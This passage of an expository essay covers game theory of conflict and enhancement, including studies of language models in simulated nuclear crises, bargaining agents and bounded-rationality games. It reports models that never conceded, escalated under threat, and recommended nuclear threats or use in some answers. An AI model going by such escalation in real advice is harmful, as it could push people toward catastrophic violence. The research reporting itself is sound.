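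| When they learned which side they were on | Gap between their predictions of the award | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the documents | about $18,500 | 28% |
| After reading the documents | about $6,900 | 6% |

Everyone had the same evidence, so the difference came from reading it as one side's advocate. This is another example of the biased simulator, and a smarter advocate wouldn't necessarily be less biased.

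In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 people play the leaders of rival countries. On average the players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Overconfidence may have caused the attacks, or aggressive people may also tend to be confident.

### Evidence from language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models from 2025 play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides stated an intention, truthfully or not, and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the other side couldn't tell that this was an accident.

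No model made a concession or withdrew in any of the 21 games. The most they did under pressure was use less violence. Threatened models escalated more often than they complied. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, the conflict escalated faster instead of reaching a settlement.

A deadline reversed the ranking of two of the models.

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
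|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended crises, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the percentages are rough.

Payne scored every game as a win for one side and a loss for the other, so a settlement that suited both couldn't count as a success for both. The results don't show how often the models would miss such a settlement when one was clearly available.

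Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice instead of having them play. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the danger. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using the weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%, a pattern that an average level of aggression would hide.

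A single answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend next time. When models were asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three models chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues didn't judge whether any answer was right, and a threat might be a reasonable choice in some of the scenarios.

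Models have also bargained where nobody could attack. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people had designed for a competition. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Models that bargain well in a market might still behave in a crisis as Payne's models did.

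### How to diagnose a dispute

A good diagnosis usually gives a risk of war rather than a firm prediction. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example where A demanded 90, an observer who knew everything A knew could say only that the risk of war was 30%. These questions help find where the risk comes from and what might reduce it.

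1. **What does each side expect from fighting?** Work out the bargaining range from the best available estimates of the odds and costs. Allow for spite, which narrows it.
2. **Do the sides agree about the odds?** Ask each side separately for its own chance of winning. If the two chances add up to more than 1, and the excess is larger than the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize, they need a forecast that both trust.
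3. **What is each side hiding?** Discount any statement that a bluffer would also make. Look for inspections that reveal the odds without revealing the battle plan.
4. **Will either side want to break the deal later?** Check whether power is shifting and whether striking first brings a large advantage. A guarantor can help, and so can slowing the shift.
5. **Which settlements has nobody proposed?** Try side payments, unequal shares, taking turns and lotteries.
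6. **What has each side already committed to?** Find out whether it knew about the other's commitments when it made its own. If the demands clash, look for a fallback that lets both keep them without fighting.
7. **Who is short of time?** If a deadline is forcing a choice, find out who set it and whether they can move it.

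## Working out what an enhancement is worth when others respond

A faster computer can hurt an agent whose colleagues or rivals know she has it, because they may change what they do, and she can lose more from that than she gains from the computer. It can't hurt an agent who works alone and can leave it switched off. To find out what an enhancement is worth to an agent when others respond, we predict what everyone will do with and without it, then compare the payoffs, both hers and everyone else's.

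### Comparing the game before and after

*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives a game that we can read as a story about two colleagues. Ann writes a report, either carefully or quickly, and Bob decides whether to check it. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob checks | Bob doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann works carefully** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Ann works quickly** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Careful work takes Ann so much effort that she does 1 point better by working quickly, whatever Bob does. Bob knows this, so he checks. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1.

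Ann gets a computer that makes careful work 2 points easier. The top row becomes 4, 1 and 0, 2, and careful work is now better for her whatever Bob does. Bob therefore stops checking, and Ann gets 0. The computer improves two of her four possible results and worsens none, yet it lowers her payoff by 3. Bob gains 1, so together they lose 2. Ann can't fix this by promising to keep working quickly, because Bob knows she would gain by breaking the promise.

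If Bob never hears about the computer, he'll go on checking and Ann will get 4. Seeman cites a related theorem by Neyman, that new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the other players don't know she has it. So predicting what an enhancement is worth requires predicting who will find out about it. What players knew about each other also mattered in the German experiment, where they trusted their partners less after seeing the partners' test scores.

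Others may react to a new ability even if nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) studies markets in which two sides let language models act for them and a regulator chooses the rules. In some cases, releasing a new model led the regulator to choose different rules, and one side gained while the other lost, even though neither side ended up using the model.

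### When weakness works as a threat

In another of Seeman's games, two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1, and one who leaves it to the other gets 3. If neither does it, both lose 10. Suppose only Bob has a computer that can do the job. Ann can't factor the number, just as a driver with no steering wheel can't swerve in the game of chicken, so Bob has to do it and Ann gets 3. If Ann gets the same computer, there are three equilibria. She gets 3 in one of them but only 1 in the other two, so she has good reason to turn down a free computer.

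In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet found this effect in repeated games and called it "the tyranny of the weak". One player can use any strategy, while the other can use only a finite automaton that can get from any of its states to any other. This condition rules out machines that punish an early mistake forever. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, which is to work out what the machine does and play the best reply to it. This does at least as well as any other strategy against every such machine. Her opponent can take advantage of this by choosing a machine whose best reply suits him.

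Suppose Ann and Bob repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Ann is unlimited, and Bob uses a machine with five states. The machine defects until Ann cooperates, then cooperates for one round. If Ann cooperates in that round too, the machine goes back to the start. If she defects, it defects for three rounds whatever she does, then goes back to the start.

| Ann's reply | Ann's average | Bob's average |
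|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate once to get the machine to cooperate, then defect | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Ann does best by always cooperating, even though the machine defects every other round. If Bob could adapt, she might refuse to cooperate until he offered equal terms, but refusing gains her nothing against a machine that can't change its strategy. With a larger machine, Bob could raise his average payoff to nearly 3.67 and leave Ann with barely more than 1.

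Bob gains because he is committed and Ann isn't. If Ann hands her choices to an identical machine, each machine waits for the other to cooperate, and both players get 1 forever, much as in a commitment race.

The threat also works only if Ann can discover what the machine does. Fortnow and Whang show in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that this can take an extremely long time in the prisoner's dilemma. A machine can defect until Ann plays a secret sequence of moves, like the combination of a lock. With 31 states, the sequence can be 30 moves long, and whatever method Ann uses, some sequence will take her more than a billion rounds to find. Faster thinking wouldn't help her, because she can only test sequences by playing them.

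### When the stronger side wins

The weaker player loses this advantage when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Whichever side Bob's machine shows, Ann can win by matching it, so the machine can't reward or punish her for her earlier moves. Fortnow and Whang prove that a program can learn to beat any finite automaton at this game in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states. More generally, Gilboa and Samet show that in a repeated game of this kind, the unlimited player can hold the machine's owner to the payoff he could guarantee himself against any opponent.

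Seeman proves that improving one player's payoffs can't lower that player's equilibrium payoff if the game was purely competitive to begin with. An enhancement can therefore backfire only where the two sides have something to gain or lose together, as Ann and Bob did with the report.

But a modest lead in computing power may be worth very little. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studies zero-sum games between two machines. Even if one always has the square of the other's number of states, its advantage shrinks to nothing as both machines grow. A lasting advantage requires exponentially more states.

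### Two agents with equal power

Economists have proved that rational traders who start with the same beliefs won't trade merely because one of them has private information. If I offer to sell you a share because I've had bad news, you can infer from the offer that something may be wrong. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask whether limited computing power could change this.

In Li and Deng's model, each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves. A predictable machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so each sequence ends in a cycle. They define a player's rationality level as the length of its cycle, and its payoff as its long-run average. At first they assume players always use their full power, so a player at level 3 must use a cycle of exactly three moves.

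Suppose Ann and Bob play Matching Pennies for 1 point a round. Ann is at level 2 and repeats heads, tails. Bob is at level 3 and repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each of Ann's moves meets each of Bob's exactly once, so both players average 1/2. Ann could raise her average to 2/3 by always showing tails, a gain of 1/6. At higher levels, both can mix heads and tails more evenly, and the most that either could gain by switching shrinks towards zero, so their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

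If both are at level 3, their cycles line up, so Ann faces the same move from Bob at the same point in every cycle. One of them wins at most half the rounds, and that player could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a cycle that wins every round. The same is true at any shared level, so they never approach an equilibrium as that level rises.

Li and Deng prove that two players whose levels keep growing and stay nearly equal can approach an equilibrium in every two-player game, provided the levels are never exactly equal after some point. If the levels stay exactly equal, the players can't do this in some games. When the levels are far apart, being unequal isn't enough. For example, a player at level 2,000 can repeat a 1,000-move cycle twice, and so fit the cycle of a rival at level 1,000 perfectly. In general, the largest number that divides both levels must become tiny compared with the levels.

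Li and Deng also let players use cycles shorter than their maximum, because it would be odd if a player at level 1,001 couldn't do what one at level 1,000 can. A player can then do better by acting weaker. Suppose Ann is at level 3 and Bob repeats heads, tails. Any three-move cycle wins her half the rounds, but she wins them all if she drops to a two-move cycle and also repeats heads, tails.

Bob would then want to change his cycle, and in Matching Pennies the two can never settle, whatever their maximum levels. Suppose Ann's cycle is at least as long as Bob's. She could match his length and win every round. If she now wins less than two thirds of rounds, she would gain more than 1/3 by doing that. Otherwise, Bob wins at most one third, and he would gain at least 1/3 by reversing all his moves.

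Li and Deng interpret this endless switching as trade, which is a stretch, because the players exchange nothing and their payoffs always add up to 1. The result also depends on the players being predictable. If each could toss a real coin, each could guarantee an average of 1/2, and neither would have a reason to switch. Ann gains by acting weaker because a shorter cycle fits Bob's, not because she fools anyone.

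Seeman gives an example in which a student actually pretends to be less able than she is. A school gives a ten-question test and puts everyone who answers seven or more in an honours class. Students earn an hour off for each answer. A moderately able student could answer all ten without much effort, but she would then have to work hard in the honours class, and her total would be 101 points. She instead answers six, goes to the regular class and gets 106. A slow student also gets 106, so she would gain nothing by becoming moderately able.

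### Private, positional and shared benefits

To work out what an enhancement is worth when many people can get it, we have to ask what happens if they all do. A private benefit comes from solving one's own problems better and doesn't affect others, like the gains of the sampling agent who worked alone. A positional benefit comes from getting ahead of rivals, so it cancels out when they get the same enhancement. A shared benefit also goes to other people.

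In the first of three hypothetical cases, a gardener pays $100 for a course on plant diseases and saves $300 worth of vegetables, which she eats herself. In the second, three equally good contestants are competing for a $9,000 prize, and a $1,000 course doubles a contestant's odds relative to the others'. In the third, a $100 course teaches someone in a village of 100 households to find one water leak that nobody else would notice, which saves every household $20.

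| Course | Effect on one person who takes it | Effect on all the others together | Effect on each person if everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening (private) | +$200 | $0 | +$200 |
| Contest (positional) | +$500 | −$1,500 | −$1,000 |
| Leaks (shared) | −$80 | +$1,980 | +$1,900 |

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Each contestant does better by taking the course, however many of the others take it, so they all take it and each ends up $1,000 worse off. The leak course is also a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody would pay for it alone, though everyone gains if everyone takes it. People deciding individually will therefore buy too much positional enhancement and too little enhancement whose benefits are shared.

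### How large each kind is

Real enhancements usually mix the three. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Two of the four markets randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. These differences were large given the median price of $12. They were also positional, because every extra dollar for a seller came from a buyer.

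Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when they dealt with Haiku buyers and $18.63 when they dealt with other Opus agents. We would expect this gap if a seller's advantage disappears once the buyer upgrades too, although the two averages may cover different items. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, which was a shared benefit if those deals would not otherwise have happened, but a positional one if the agents took them from somebody else. The people with the weaker model didn't notice that they were doing worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that consumers with less capable agents lose significant amounts of money to those with stronger ones.

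*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes how much value agents create from how they divide it. In its simulated supply chains, more capable models created more value together, but the split depended strongly on which company had made the model. The weakest models were about ten times as likely as the better ones to accept deals that left them worse off than no deal. In these simulations, greater capability mainly benefited both sides, though it also helped a model avoid deals that were bad for it.

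Shared effects can also be harmful. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. An agent won a round by using the resource when there was room or staying away when there wasn't. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, populations of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. They almost never overloaded it when there was plenty of room.

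When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in about 92% of rounds, while some of its members won 84% of the time, probably by staying away. The simplest agents, which just tossed coins, would have overloaded it in only about 26% of rounds. But Johnson had set the odds to match the resource's capacity, which the other agents didn't know. Part of the simple agents' success therefore came from their designer's knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence that simple agents do better.

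Jones has pointed out that a person who scores 30 IQ points higher than another earns only about 30% more on average, but a country whose average is 30 points higher has average wages about 700% higher. If intelligence mainly helped people get ahead of others, the difference would be larger between individuals than between countries, because raising everyone's score would change little. Jones concludes that most of the benefit goes to other people. In a 2012 post on the economics website Econlib, he suggested that abler groups are better at keeping a truce, so abler countries should waste less effort fighting over existing wealth.

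Critics reply that wealth also raises IQ scores, since richer countries have better schools, food and health care. Average scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many rich countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Some of the national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. And as a reader of Jones's post remarked, Sweden and Italy have about the same average score, so something else must explain why Swedes trust one another more.

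The Warwick experiment avoids these problems because it compares people of the same ability in different groups. They earned somewhat less in low-scoring groups, which supports the idea that a person's ability also benefits others, but the effect was far smaller than the gap between countries would suggest.

### Whether cleverer people would be more dangerous

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that the shared effects of cognitive enhancement could be disastrous. Enhancement would speed up science, and science gives more and more people the means to do enormous harm. In the mid-twentieth century, only a few states could have destroyed the world, with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that millions of people may eventually be able to do so, perhaps with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement doesn't make malicious people less malicious, and a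 single attack could be catastrophic. They conclude that we shouldn't pursue cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement, treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk is then about 10%. If enhancement raises the number of capable people to ten million, the risk rises to 63%. To keep it at 10%, each person would have to become ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Making the average person kinder may not achieve this, because the danger comes from the few people who are least kind.

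Fenton (2010) replies in *The perils of failing to enhance* that faster science may be what makes effective moral enhancement possible. The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese combine these points in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* and argue that Persson and Savulescu's proposal threatens the moral enhancement it calls for. These replies show that delay has drawbacks, but reaching moral enhancement sooner helps only if it comes before the weapons.

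*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated. A person who sees more clearly how her choices affect others may treat them better even if her motives stay the same. Better reasoning can also help people foresee dangers and work together against them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, while they had nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

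The experiments support this reply only in part. More capable groups cooperated more in repeated games, but someone planning a single irreversible attack doesn't expect another round, so better reasoning would have to reduce the danger mainly by helping others detect and stop attacks. In the example, if ten times as many people could cause a catastrophe, new defences would have to stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to keep the risk the same.
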